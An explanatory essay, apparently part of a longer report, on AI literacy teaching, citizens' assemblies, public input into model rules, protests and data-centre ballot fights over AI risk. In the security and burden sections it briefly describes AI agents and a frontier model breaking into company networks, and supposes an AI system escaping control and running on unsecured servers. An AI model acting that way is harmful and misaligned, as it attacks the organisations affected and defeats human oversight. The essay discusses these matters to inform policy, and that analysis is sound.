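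The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists the ethical issues that run through the framework's 22 competences: fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy, intellectual property, misinformation and environmental sustainability. The list omits loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, though a teacher could raise both under accountability. The framework will feed into a test of AI literacy in PISA 2029, the OECD's international comparison of fifteen-year-olds. Many of the first pupils to learn from the framework will have left school by then.

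UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, published its own framework of twelve AI competencies for students in 2024, including "human agency", "safe and responsible use" and "architecture design". None of the competencies' titles mentions catastrophic harm, but a lesson on human agency could easily cover who can switch a system off. Like the OECD's framework, UNESCO's is a guide for people who write curricula, so its effect depends on how each country and teacher uses it.

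### What employers must teach

The EU's AI Act makes companies that develop AI systems, and organisations that use them in their work, responsible for teaching their staff about AI. From February 2025 they had to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to take measures to "support the development" of it, according to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026). Employers also don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

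In the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers explained that they softened the duty because companies had told them a strict one didn't suit every kind of business and created extra work, especially for small firms. That complaint is fair for a bakery that uses AI to plan its deliveries, but the softer duty also applies to companies whose staff work with far more dangerous systems.

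This training could cover severe risks, because the Act's definition of AI literacy includes awareness of AI's risks and "possible harm it can cause". In practice, a travel agency may well think it is enough to teach staff not to paste passport numbers into a chatbot. The European Commission's guidance prescribes no curriculum, assessment or certificate, as Interface points out, so employers don't have to check whether staff learned anything. The duty also covers only staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, not the people on whom the organisation uses it.

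### What free courses teach

Anyone with an internet connection can study AI for free. More than a million people have signed up for *Elements of AI*, a course that the University of Helsinki and a Finnish company launched in 2018. It explains machine learning and neural networks in plain language. Its original final chapter mentioned superintelligence only to say that it was naive to think a conscious, superintelligent AI could emerge by accident. Many learners will therefore have seen the argument about loss of control presented as a misconception.

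AI companies also offer free courses, mostly about using AI. Anthropic's *AI Fluency* teaches people to decide what to give to an AI, describe the task well, judge the result and take responsibility for it. These skills are useful, and they also make people better customers. A company has less reason to teach the public how to find flaws in its safety claims.

Courses on AI safety address severe risks directly. BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit, runs free online courses in which small groups discuss readings on alignment and AI policy, and the Center for AI Safety offers a free textbook. These courses are the most likely to teach someone like Daniel to read a test result. But they mostly attract people who are already interested, and BlueDot mainly wants to bring people into the field. The number of graduates who find jobs in AI safety is a sensible measure of its success at that, but it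 doesn't show whether a course for everyone would work. When people who think the danger is grave choose the readings, they also need to include strong opposing arguments, or the course will be one-sided, like the Harvard talk.

### Guarding against harm

Teaching people to protect themselves has the clearest evidence behind it, at least for computer security. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. It added that good security practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers' AI agents exploit familiar weaknesses, but faster and more cheaply. An agent can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for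 years. The agents' activity is also conspicuous, so defenders can detect it easily for now.

A week after talking to organisations about attacks that had already happened, the NCSC gave a sterner warning. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The UK's AI Security Institute had built the network to follow many good practices, without deliberately adding a way in. But nobody was defending it, and a setup error gave the model more access than the institute intended, so the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It still thinks the latest models could probably get into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of basic standards. It expects models that anyone can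 download to reach similar ability during 2027, and now wants organisations to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours.

Households can install updates promptly, use passkeys (a login method that replaces passwords), keep a backup that isn't connected to the internet and agree on a family code word in case a caller has cloned someone's voice. In 2025 the European Commission urged households to keep enough supplies for 72 hours. Towns can prepare too, for instance by having the local clinic practise working from paper records for a day. These supplies and drills would help in a blackout, whether a person, an AI or a storm caused it.

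Household preparations are much less effective against catastrophic AI harm. In an engineered epidemic, masks and stored food could help a family avoid infection for a while, but they would still depend on others to make a vaccine. A three-day supply of water is little help if the power stays off for three months. No household can correct a mistake that a frontier developer makes in training, because the system may cause harm before any customer has used it.

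Good security also mainly protects those who practise it, which is a serious limitation if an AI system escapes control and looks for computers to run on. Suppose a million servers could run it and their owners secure 99% of them. The system could still use the other 10,000. Better security would slow the system down but would not restore human control, and no preparation would help after human extinction.

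### Who should carry the burden

Critics object that lessons in self-protection shift the burden from the companies that create a danger to the people exposed to it. The oil company BP did something similar in the 2000s when it promoted the idea of a personal "carbon footprint", which encouraged people to think about their own flights and heating rather than about what BP sold. An AI company could likewise respond to complaints about fraud only with advice on how to spot it.

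In the economics of law, Guido Calabresi argued that responsibility for an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million to stop its chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Giving 100 million users an hour's lesson on chemical weapons would cost $1 billion if their time is worth $10 an hour, and it wouldn't stop a user who wants the weapon. The developer should clearly be responsible for preventing this harm. But some precautions are only possible for the public, such as a family taking a minute to agree on a code word that protects them from voice-cloning scams.

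Governments can both educate the public and impose duties on developers, but politicians may be tempted to rely on education alone because it is cheaper and meets less opposition from companies. A course that teaches people to judge safety claims raises this concern less than one that teaches only self-defence, because its graduates can ask developers for evidence. People will need some self-defence even if governments are strict. A developer can't recall copies of a model it has released for anyone to download, and people will need to know how to protect themselves from criminals who use those copies, whoever is to blame.

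## What citizens conclude after studying the question

A considered judgement is the view a person holds after learning the main facts, hearing the best arguments on each side and discussing them with people who disagree. It may be the same view they started with. Somebody usually has to organise this process, called deliberation, because few people will study AI policy for days on their own.

People answer polls in seconds, and someone who says AI is developing too fast may never have thought about the downsides of a slowdown. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls can give only broad indicators of how people might judge particular proposals. Consultations are open to anyone, so they mostly collect the views of companies, campaigners and others with a strong interest. A vote can settle a question, but voters don't have to study it first.

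### How assemblies and deliberative polls work

In a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group studies a question and writes recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that the centre, part of a Swiss technical university, held over four days in November 2025:

1. **Selection.** The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who filled in a questionnaire, 177 could give four days. A weighted draw picked 40 of them, so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and politics.
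2. **Briefing.** A professor from the centre explained how AI works and what it needs in data, computing power and energy.
3. **Questioning.** Participants questioned experts and two members of the national parliament.
4. **Small groups.** They sorted their concerns into eight clusters, chose five issues and drafted proposals on each.
5. **Decision.** The whole assembly debated the wording on a large screen, voted where it disagreed and approved 20 proposals.

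Sending letters to randomly chosen people doesn't eliminate self-selection, since only one recipient in forty volunteered. University graduates made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire and 49% of the volunteers, and the draw reduced their share to 37.5% of the assembly. But no draw can correct for traits that the questionnaire doesn't measure, such as being unusually keen to spend two weekends on AI.

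A deliberative poll measures how people's views change after they study and discuss a subject, and participants don't have to reach agreement. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, devised the method in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample, send everyone balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the subject in small groups and question opposing experts, and then repeat the survey. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating. Suppose support for licensing AI developers rises from 50% to 65% among participants and from 50% to 54% in the control group. News events could explain 4 points of the participants' increase, and the other 11 would be attributed to deliberation.

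### What citizens have concluded about AI

Stanford's lab has run several of these polls. Its *People Shaping AI* reports on one from November 2025, in which 503 people in the United States and India considered AI agents. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, were partners. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to those uses if an agent had to get the user's approval before finalising an action. Executives welcomed the results, though the lab names no product that a company changed because of them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, participants in two earlier forums that Meta ran with the lab similarly accepted many uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed.

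In October 2025 the lab also ran *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, with 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. Both groups discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care, and each had a control group. The law doesn't cover generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs Global Dialogues, in which about a thousand people in dozens of countries answer questions online in their own words and vote on each other's answers. In earlier rounds, people tended to trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. The project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announced a round, linked to the Stanford forum, on how much freedom agents should have when they act for users. These dialogues are quick, but participants don't spend days with experts,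 so the results are closer to a good poll than to considered judgement.

European exercises have been smaller and more concerned with who governs AI. In 2023 the campaign group Connected by Data brought eleven people from across England together for a week, at the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit. Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens, as Davies (2023) reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*. The government had not commissioned the panel and had no duty to respond to its recommendations.

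Belgium commissioned a citizens' panel on AI when it held the presidency of the EU's Council. Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens' panel on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that 16,000 invitations produced a panel of 60. Press Club Brussels' *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* reports that the members wrote a vision with nine key messages over three weekends, and concluded that some distance remained between citizens' concerns and the EU's AI Act. But negotiators had agreed on the Act's text in December 2023, two months before the panel first met, so the panel could no longer change it.

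The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, held workshops with 47 people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton for *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025). Participants saw economic growth as only one part of the public good, and wanted AI used "only where necessary and effective". Local researchers recruited people often left out of AI research, so the group was more varied but not a random sample.

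In spring 2026, Snohomish County, Washington, asked an assembly of residents how the county itself should use AI. The assembly met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. New America reports 40 participants, while Sanford (2026), in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, reports 29, perhaps because some dropped out. The county council formally recognised the assembly's work in July, but this did not amount to adopting its proposals.

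### Whether anyone asked about catastrophe

Almost none of these groups considered catastrophic AI harm. The English panel came closest, because its members watched the closing session of the government's summit on the dangers of the most capable systems (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4*, 2023).

In the Swiss questionnaire, more respondents worried about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable than about job losses, with 63% very or extremely concerned about the former. None of the assembly's 20 proposals deals with that danger, though in a preamble the participants called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on what AI systems can decide by themselves. They may have thought that a Swiss assembly could do little about American and Chinese developers, or they may have given priority to other subjects on the second weekend.

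Studying AI made people more positive about it in at least two of these exercises. The Swiss participants reported a more favourable view of AI by the end, and members of the English panel grew more hopeful as they learned the limits of current systems, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI*. They were reassured partly by learning that an AI system was not the equivalent of a human agent. That was a fair description in 2023, but a panel today would have to hear about systems that carry out long tasks by themselves and have hacked real companies. The audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk became more worried after hearing an argument that AI poses an extinction risk. Nobody has yet asked a representative group to judge that argument after several days with the best speakers on both sides, so neither result predicts what such a group would conclude.

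Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, want an assembly to decide how fast frontier AI should advance. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters who work together can catch a stag, but one who doubts the others will settle for a hare. The United States and China might likewise prefer a shared slowdown and race only because neither trusts the other. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators brought in by AI companies can't reassure a rival government, so a slowdown also needs a witness that all sides find credible. They think an assembly independent of companies and governments could fill that role. This could help if both governments do prefer a shared slowdown, but a leader who cares more about winning than about shared safety will keep racing however trustworthy the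 witness is.

### The Cambridge review board, 1976–77

Lay people have assessed the risk of a catastrophe before. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. Some biologists feared that altered bacteria could escape and spread disease. Scientists had agreed on precautions at Asilomar in California the year before, and the National Institutes of Health, the federal agency that funds medical research, had just issued guidelines. But the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, didn't think scientists should settle the matter alone. The city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, later extended it, and had a board of residents examine the danger.

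The board's eight members included a nurse who was also a nun, a structural engineer, a doctor and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None worked on recombinant DNA. They spent more than 100 hours over about four months studying the research, and held a mock trial in which opposing scientists could challenge each other. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines and extra conditions, including more safety training and a city committee to oversee the work. They wrote that the pursuit of knowledge cannot justify risks to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". The council put the board's conditions into law in February.

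Cambridge suffered no disaster, and within a few years biotechnology companies were moving there. Places that relied on the federal guidelines alone suffered none either, so Cambridge's extra conditions may not have prevented anything. The case still shows that people without training in a field can understand a dispute between its experts and write workable rules. But the Cambridge citizens had two advantages that an AI assembly would probably lack. The riskier research stopped while they worked, and the city had authority over the laboratories, whereas AI companies can train their models elsewhere.

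### Public input into model rules

Some developers have asked the public how their AI should behave. This is a separate kind of exercise because it covers only how a model answers and acts. The company still decides whether to build a more powerful one.

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles. In the original method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit the principles, and further training rewards answers that follow them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for such a document and vote on each other's proposals. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Researchers removed duplicates and turned the statements with broad support into principles. They then trained one small model on these principles and another on Anthropic's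 own constitution. The two constitutions overlapped by about half.

The two models did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles gave less biased answers about social groups. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore treats this as evidence that public input can improve a model. It is evidence of improvement on bias, but the researchers didn't test whether the model would resist shutdown or help make a weapon. Both were research models, but one principle from the project, on respect for people with disabilities, went into the constitution for Claude 3, which Anthropic released in 2024.

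In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, thinks it fell far short of what the company's reach would allow. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers from its models, compared their views with its written rules for model behaviour and changed some of the rules. In both companies' projects, people voted or gave ratings but did not deliberate, and each company decided what to adopt.

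Since then Anthropic has collected opinions on a far larger scale. Landemore reports that it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users about their use of AI and their hopes for it. But a small internal team, rather than the public, drafted the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a stronger role for the public, in which 100 representative citizens would serve for two years, train for three months and select three constitutions from a pool of candidates.

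Even a constitution that everybody helped write would offer limited protection against a loss of control, because better rules don't help if an AI system doesn't follow them.

### How much power citizens had

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, complained in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that officials often invite people to take part without giving them any power. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win people over or "cure" them of their objections. Informing, consultation and placation let people hear and be heard, and on the placation rung they may give official advice that those in power remain free to reject. People gain real power through partnership, delegated power and citizen control. The exercises above fit roughly as follows:

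| Exercise | Who decided what to do with the result | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|
| English, Belgian and Swiss panels; Ada Lovelace Institute workshops | governments and other bodies, none bound to act | consultation |
| Stanford's industry forum | the companies | consultation |
| Public input into model rules | Anthropic and OpenAI | consultation |
| Snohomish County | the county council | placation |
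| Cambridge review board | the city council, which adopted its conditions | placation on paper, close to partnership in practice |

Campaigners who marched in London in February 2026 asked the British government to "back binding Citizens' Assemblies on AI and implement their decisions", according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). This would give the assemblies delegated power. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* notes that earlier movements on climate and economics often made the same demand, usually with little success. Ireland may hold an assembly sooner. A parliamentary committee there recommended one on AI in June, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the government could refuse that assembly's advice.

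### Objections to relying on assemblies

Whoever writes an assembly's briefing can influence its conclusions. The EPFL AI Center hosted the Swiss assembly, and one of its professors gave the opening lecture. One of the resulting proposals was lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example recipient. An independent association ran the discussions, and participants rated the centre's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but people can't easily notice an argument that nobody presented to them. Organisers can reduce the problem by having opponents check the materials, as Stanford did with academics and nonprofits. They could also run two assemblies with briefings from rival teams and compare the conclusions. That would cost twice as much, but it seems worth it for a question about extinction.

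Sponsors can also ignore the result. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate "without filter". He later dropped or weakened many of them, and the members gave his government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Making decisions binding would prevent this, but people could then complain that a few dozen unelected members were ruling millions who had never studied the question. That complaint has some statistical support, because even a perfectly random sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. A proposal backed by 60% of the members could therefore lack majority support among the public.

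It is better for an assembly on AI to propose policy and for voters or others with a wider mandate to decide. Defenders of assemblies often compare them to juries, which also make grave decisions for everyone else, but a binding assembly would have broader power because it could set policy for a country instead of deciding one case. In Ireland, an assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters did so by referendum in 2018. A government could also promise in advance to answer each proposal publicly by a fixed date, which would make it harder to quietly ignore the assembly.

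The remaining problem is speed. DemocracyNext promotes assemblies, but its *New Paper* concedes that they are slow, expensive and hard to scale up. Cambridge took seven months to get from the first halt to the new law, and in 2026 that was long enough for several generations of AI models. Taiwan has shown that deliberation can be faster. In 2024, according to Tang, the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent adverts made with AI. It then chose 447 people to deliberate in groups of ten, where each had to convince the other nine before an idea could go forward. By July Taiwan had passed a law requiring online platforms to verify their advertisers' identities. However, fraudulent adverts are a far easier subject than the pace of frontier AI, because few voters opposed getting rid of them.

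Landemore proposes starting with a worldwide consultation run through the AI companies' own chatbots. This could produce a draft within months, which slower assemblies would then correct. She admits that the models might distort what people tell them. *The Economist* compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. Another problem is that the companies would be running a consultation about their own power.

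Some decisions will always be too urgent for an assembly. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* (2026) argues that specialists should diagnose technical failures and officials should respond to emergencies, but that citizens can set the limits of emergency powers beforehand and judge afterwards whether officials respected them. For example, an assembly could decide in advance what evidence of danger would justify switching off a widely used model, so that officials could act within hours if that evidence appeared.

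## Public pressure through votes, protests and local refusals

A government can ignore a citizens' assembly and lose little. Pressure means that decision-makers stand to lose votes, money, time or reputation if they make a certain decision, whereas persuasion changes what they believe about it. Suppose a senator thinks licensing AI developers is a bad idea. A campaigner might persuade her otherwise by showing that licences have prevented accidents in other industries. But if she won her last election by 3,000 votes, and 4,000 of her supporters say they won't vote unless she backs licensing, she may vote for it even though she still thinks it is a bad idea.

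Pressure can work faster than persuasion, but it works just as well for bad demands, and its effect lasts only as long as the threat behind it. Once those 4,000 people lose interest in AI, the senator can vote to repeal the licences. Companies can also pressure her, and they usually have more money to spend on it.

### Ways to raise the cost

Voting for a candidate is a blunt way to influence AI policy, because voters must also accept the candidate's views on issues like taxes and abortion. Few people will switch sides over AI while only 6% of American voters list it among their top two issues. A ballot measure avoids this problem by putting a single issue to voters, so someone who would never choose a mayor based on a data centre can still vote against building one.

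Between elections, people can call, write to or visit their legislators. They can also protest, which takes up the target's time and embarrasses it. Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025. He said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a one-day protest doesn't put pressure on a company, and that campaigners create pressure "by coming every day, by actually being annoying".

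Boycotts rarely reduce a company's sales by much. If 100,000 people cancel a $20 monthly subscription, a company with annual revenue of $30 billion loses $24 million a year, or 0.08% of its revenue. OpenAI faced a larger boycott in February 2026, after it agreed to supply AI to the US military. The research firm Sensor Tower found that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day, and OpenAI soon added limits on domestic surveillance to the contract. Meanwhile, Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart. Customers can punish a company for its conduct this way, but they don't slow the AI race if they switch to another frontier developer.

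Residents can also ask a local government to refuse a building permit. This gives them power over a data centre but not over a model, which a company can train in one place and release everywhere.

### Letters, declarations and briefings

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. The letter got a lot of attention, but the signatories didn't threaten to do anything if the laboratories refused, so the laboratories risked little by refusing.

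In October 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. No country has adopted the ban.

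*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. More than 40 organisations have endorsed it, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America and PauseAI. These groups disagree about many other things, so their concern is harder to dismiss as the view of one party. But they may also disagree about what the declaration requires. An actor might want a ban on digital replicas of performers, while PauseAI campaigns for a global halt to the development of more powerful AI. The declaration has had no traceable effect on any law or company so far.

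ControlAI approaches legislators one at a time and asks them to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. At least a hundred British parliamentarians, roughly one in fourteen members of the two houses combined, have publicly agreed. Withdrawing their support would cause them some embarrassment, but they have expressed it only in statements, without voting on a bill.

A smaller request may have achieved more. In August 2025, PauseAI's British branch published a letter, signed by more than 60 UK politicians, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A few months later, Google did give the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have planned to do so anyway, and the campaign didn't slow development. Still, one would expect pressure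 to work in a case like this, where campaigners could point to a specific promise that the company could keep with little sacrifice.

### Protests and a hunger strike

In February 2026, about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in London. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a British group that focuses mainly on harm AI already causes. Each group brought about half of the marchers, so perhaps 150 people had come to demand a pause. The march made international news, but no policy change can be traced to it.

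Two people attended PauseAI's first British protest, in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). The organisers say that attendance has doubled roughly every seven months since the group began. At that rate, it would grow from 300 to a million by the end of 2032. That would be too late if AI killed everyone by 2030, as some people think it could. The organisers hope that a frightening event will bring out large crowds sooner. Something like this happened on a small scale in September 2026, when Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI within days, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and serious warnings of human extinction.

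It is much easier to sign up to a cause than to attend a protest. On a Saturday in July, hundreds of people marched between the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*). On Thursday 17 September, when AI was prominent in the news, only about two dozen attended a rally outside a software conference in the same city (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*), probably partly because it was held on a weekday morning. The September protesters wanted companies to stop racing each other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had endorsed a slowdown several days before the rally, so the rally can't have caused his endorsement (Barmann, 2026, *Tuesday Morning Topline*).

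On 20 October, protesters walked out to demand a freeze on AI development until Congress and the public could set rules. The walkout reached 50 American cities and campuses, but again drew only about two dozen people in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Irreplaceable, a nonprofit launched in August by climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions, organised it.

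*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), published by a small news site, gives the largest attendance figure, about 1,000 at a PauseAI rally on 21 November. Two weeks later, hundreds marched through London behind giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to both Mills and *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026).

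Some protesters have taken greater personal risks. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, police arrested demonstrators at its San Francisco headquarters (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Four days later, Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike there. His main demand was that Anthropic stop working on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. He also demanded, among other things, that the company spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty and put a notice on its products titled "AI might kill everyone" (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). He set eight conditions and would end the strike if any one were met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026).

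Callender said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go without food for more than 40 days (Ferreira, 2026, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). A second person joined him on the second day, and several others sat with him at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving.

On the eighth day of Callender's hunger strike, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before using new frontier models to help develop their successors (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*). These measures overlap with what Callender wanted, but they are poor evidence that the strike worked. Amodei said the delay was to improve security and alignment, and he had supported slowing down since September. A company is also unlikely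 to rearrange a major training run because of one week of protest. Still, Amodei's explanation doesn't settle the matter, because companies have a reason not to admit that pressure moved them. Callender evidently wasn't satisfied and was still fasting two days later. Guido Reichstadter had fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days in 2025, and the company carried on developing models.

### Why opponents of data centres win more often

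Opponents of data centres have achieved far more. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Local opposition had already blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in about three months of 2025, according to the research project Data Center Watch.

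The economist Mancur Olson offered an explanation for this kind of difference in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A treaty that prevents an AI catastrophe protects people whether or not they marched for it, and one more marcher hardly changes the chance of getting it, so many people who want the treaty will leave the marching to others. A few hundred households beside a planned data centre have much more reason to act. Each has a lot to lose, their votes can decide the result, and they know the date of the decision.

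The same reasoning favours frontier developers, since there are only a handful of them and each stands to gain billions from a favourable law.

Neighbours also have reasons to object that are unrelated to catastrophe, including utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B. A vote against a data centre is therefore not necessarily a vote for slower AI, though some people surely meant it as both.

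### Whether blocking a data centre lowers the risk of catastrophe

After Tucson's council rejected the Project Blue data center in August 2025, the developer continued to pursue the project outside the city. It switched to a cooling system that uses much less water and made a deal with the local electricity company. Residents won a concession on water use, but the developer still planned to build the data center in the Tucson area.

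Refusals could reduce the total amount of computing power if enough places refused. How much time this would buy depends on how fast the total is growing. Suppose a developer's computing power grows 2.5 times a year. If it permanently loses a share *f* of what it planned to have, it reaches any given level later by ln(1/(1 − *f*)) ÷ ln 2.5 years:

| Share of planned computing power lost | Delay |
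|---|---|
| 10% | about 6 weeks |
| 25% | about 4 months |
| 50% | about 9 months |

In November, Anthropic chose a delay of about six weeks and said it would use the time to improve its safeguards. A company that is only waiting for a building has no obligation to do the same. Such a company could also protect its training runs by giving customers less computing power, in which case a shortage would slow ordinary users before it slowed frontier research.

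The effect of a local refusal also depends on where the company builds instead. Moving from one American county to another hardly changes the risk of catastrophe, but moving to a country with weaker security or less outside scrutiny may make the company's models easier to steal and the site harder for the US government to inspect or shut down. Refusals could also affect some developers more than others. A careful company that builds near towns might lose ground to a careless one that builds in a desert, which would raise the risk in the same way as pressure on a single developer.

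A national moratorium on new data centres, like the one Senator Bernie Sanders called for in December 2025, would stop companies from simply moving to the next county. They could still build in other countries, and the moratorium would delay data centres for hospitals and weather forecasts unless the law made exceptions.

The more plausible benefit is political. Forty-one ballot measures show politicians that people will vote on an issue connected with AI, and residents who have organised once can do so again. But many, like Ruth, the retired physics teacher, will stop organising once they have won. Campaigners who want to reduce catastrophic risk would have to give these residents a reason to care about what the computers do as well as where they are located.

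### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. According to Transformer, its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, and it aims to support candidates who favour a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who don't. It named as its first target Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on the safety of frontier models and was running for Congress. Such an announcement can influence other legislators before anyone votes, because they see that sponsoring a similar bill might bring them well-funded opposition.

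Groups that favour regulation have also received money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. The donation helps advocates of regulation but also makes them partly dependent on a company they want to regulate. PauseAI's British branch, by comparison, runs on about £100,000 a year.

The number of votes such money wins is hard to measure. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and he lost. But Donald Trump won the state by 11 points on the same day, so Brown might have lost anyway. Most of Fairshake's advertising didn't mention cryptocurrency, which suggests that an unpopular industry does better by talking about something else. Companies couldn't avoid the subject in the ballot measures on data centres, because the question itself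 named it.

### The dispute over a mass movement

Some people who fear catastrophic AI harm think that a mass movement against it would make matters worse. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, made the best-known version of this case in September 2025. It rests on four claims:

1. Useful demands change quickly, and mass movements can't change theirs.
2. More popular causes will take the movement over.
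3. Organised support will make genuine support look fake.
4. The movement's worst behaviour will discredit the experts.

Leicht points out that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, would already have an unworkable demand. The 2023 letter is evidence for this, since models far beyond GPT-4 are now in everyday use. AI safety has no single demand that could last for years, as leaving the European Union did for British campaigners. It also has no visible measure of success. Road safety campaigners can check whether fewer people die as they move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling.

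Campaigners can partly avoid this problem by demanding an outcome and leaving the details to specialists. The 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence sets conditions for lifting the ban and mentions no particular model, so it won't go out of date in the same way. PauseAI uses its demand as its name, which makes the demand hard to forget. But a general demand makes it easier for politicians to satisfy the public with a weak law. Leicht expects this, and thinks many AI policies would satisfy the wish for regulation without making anyone much safer.

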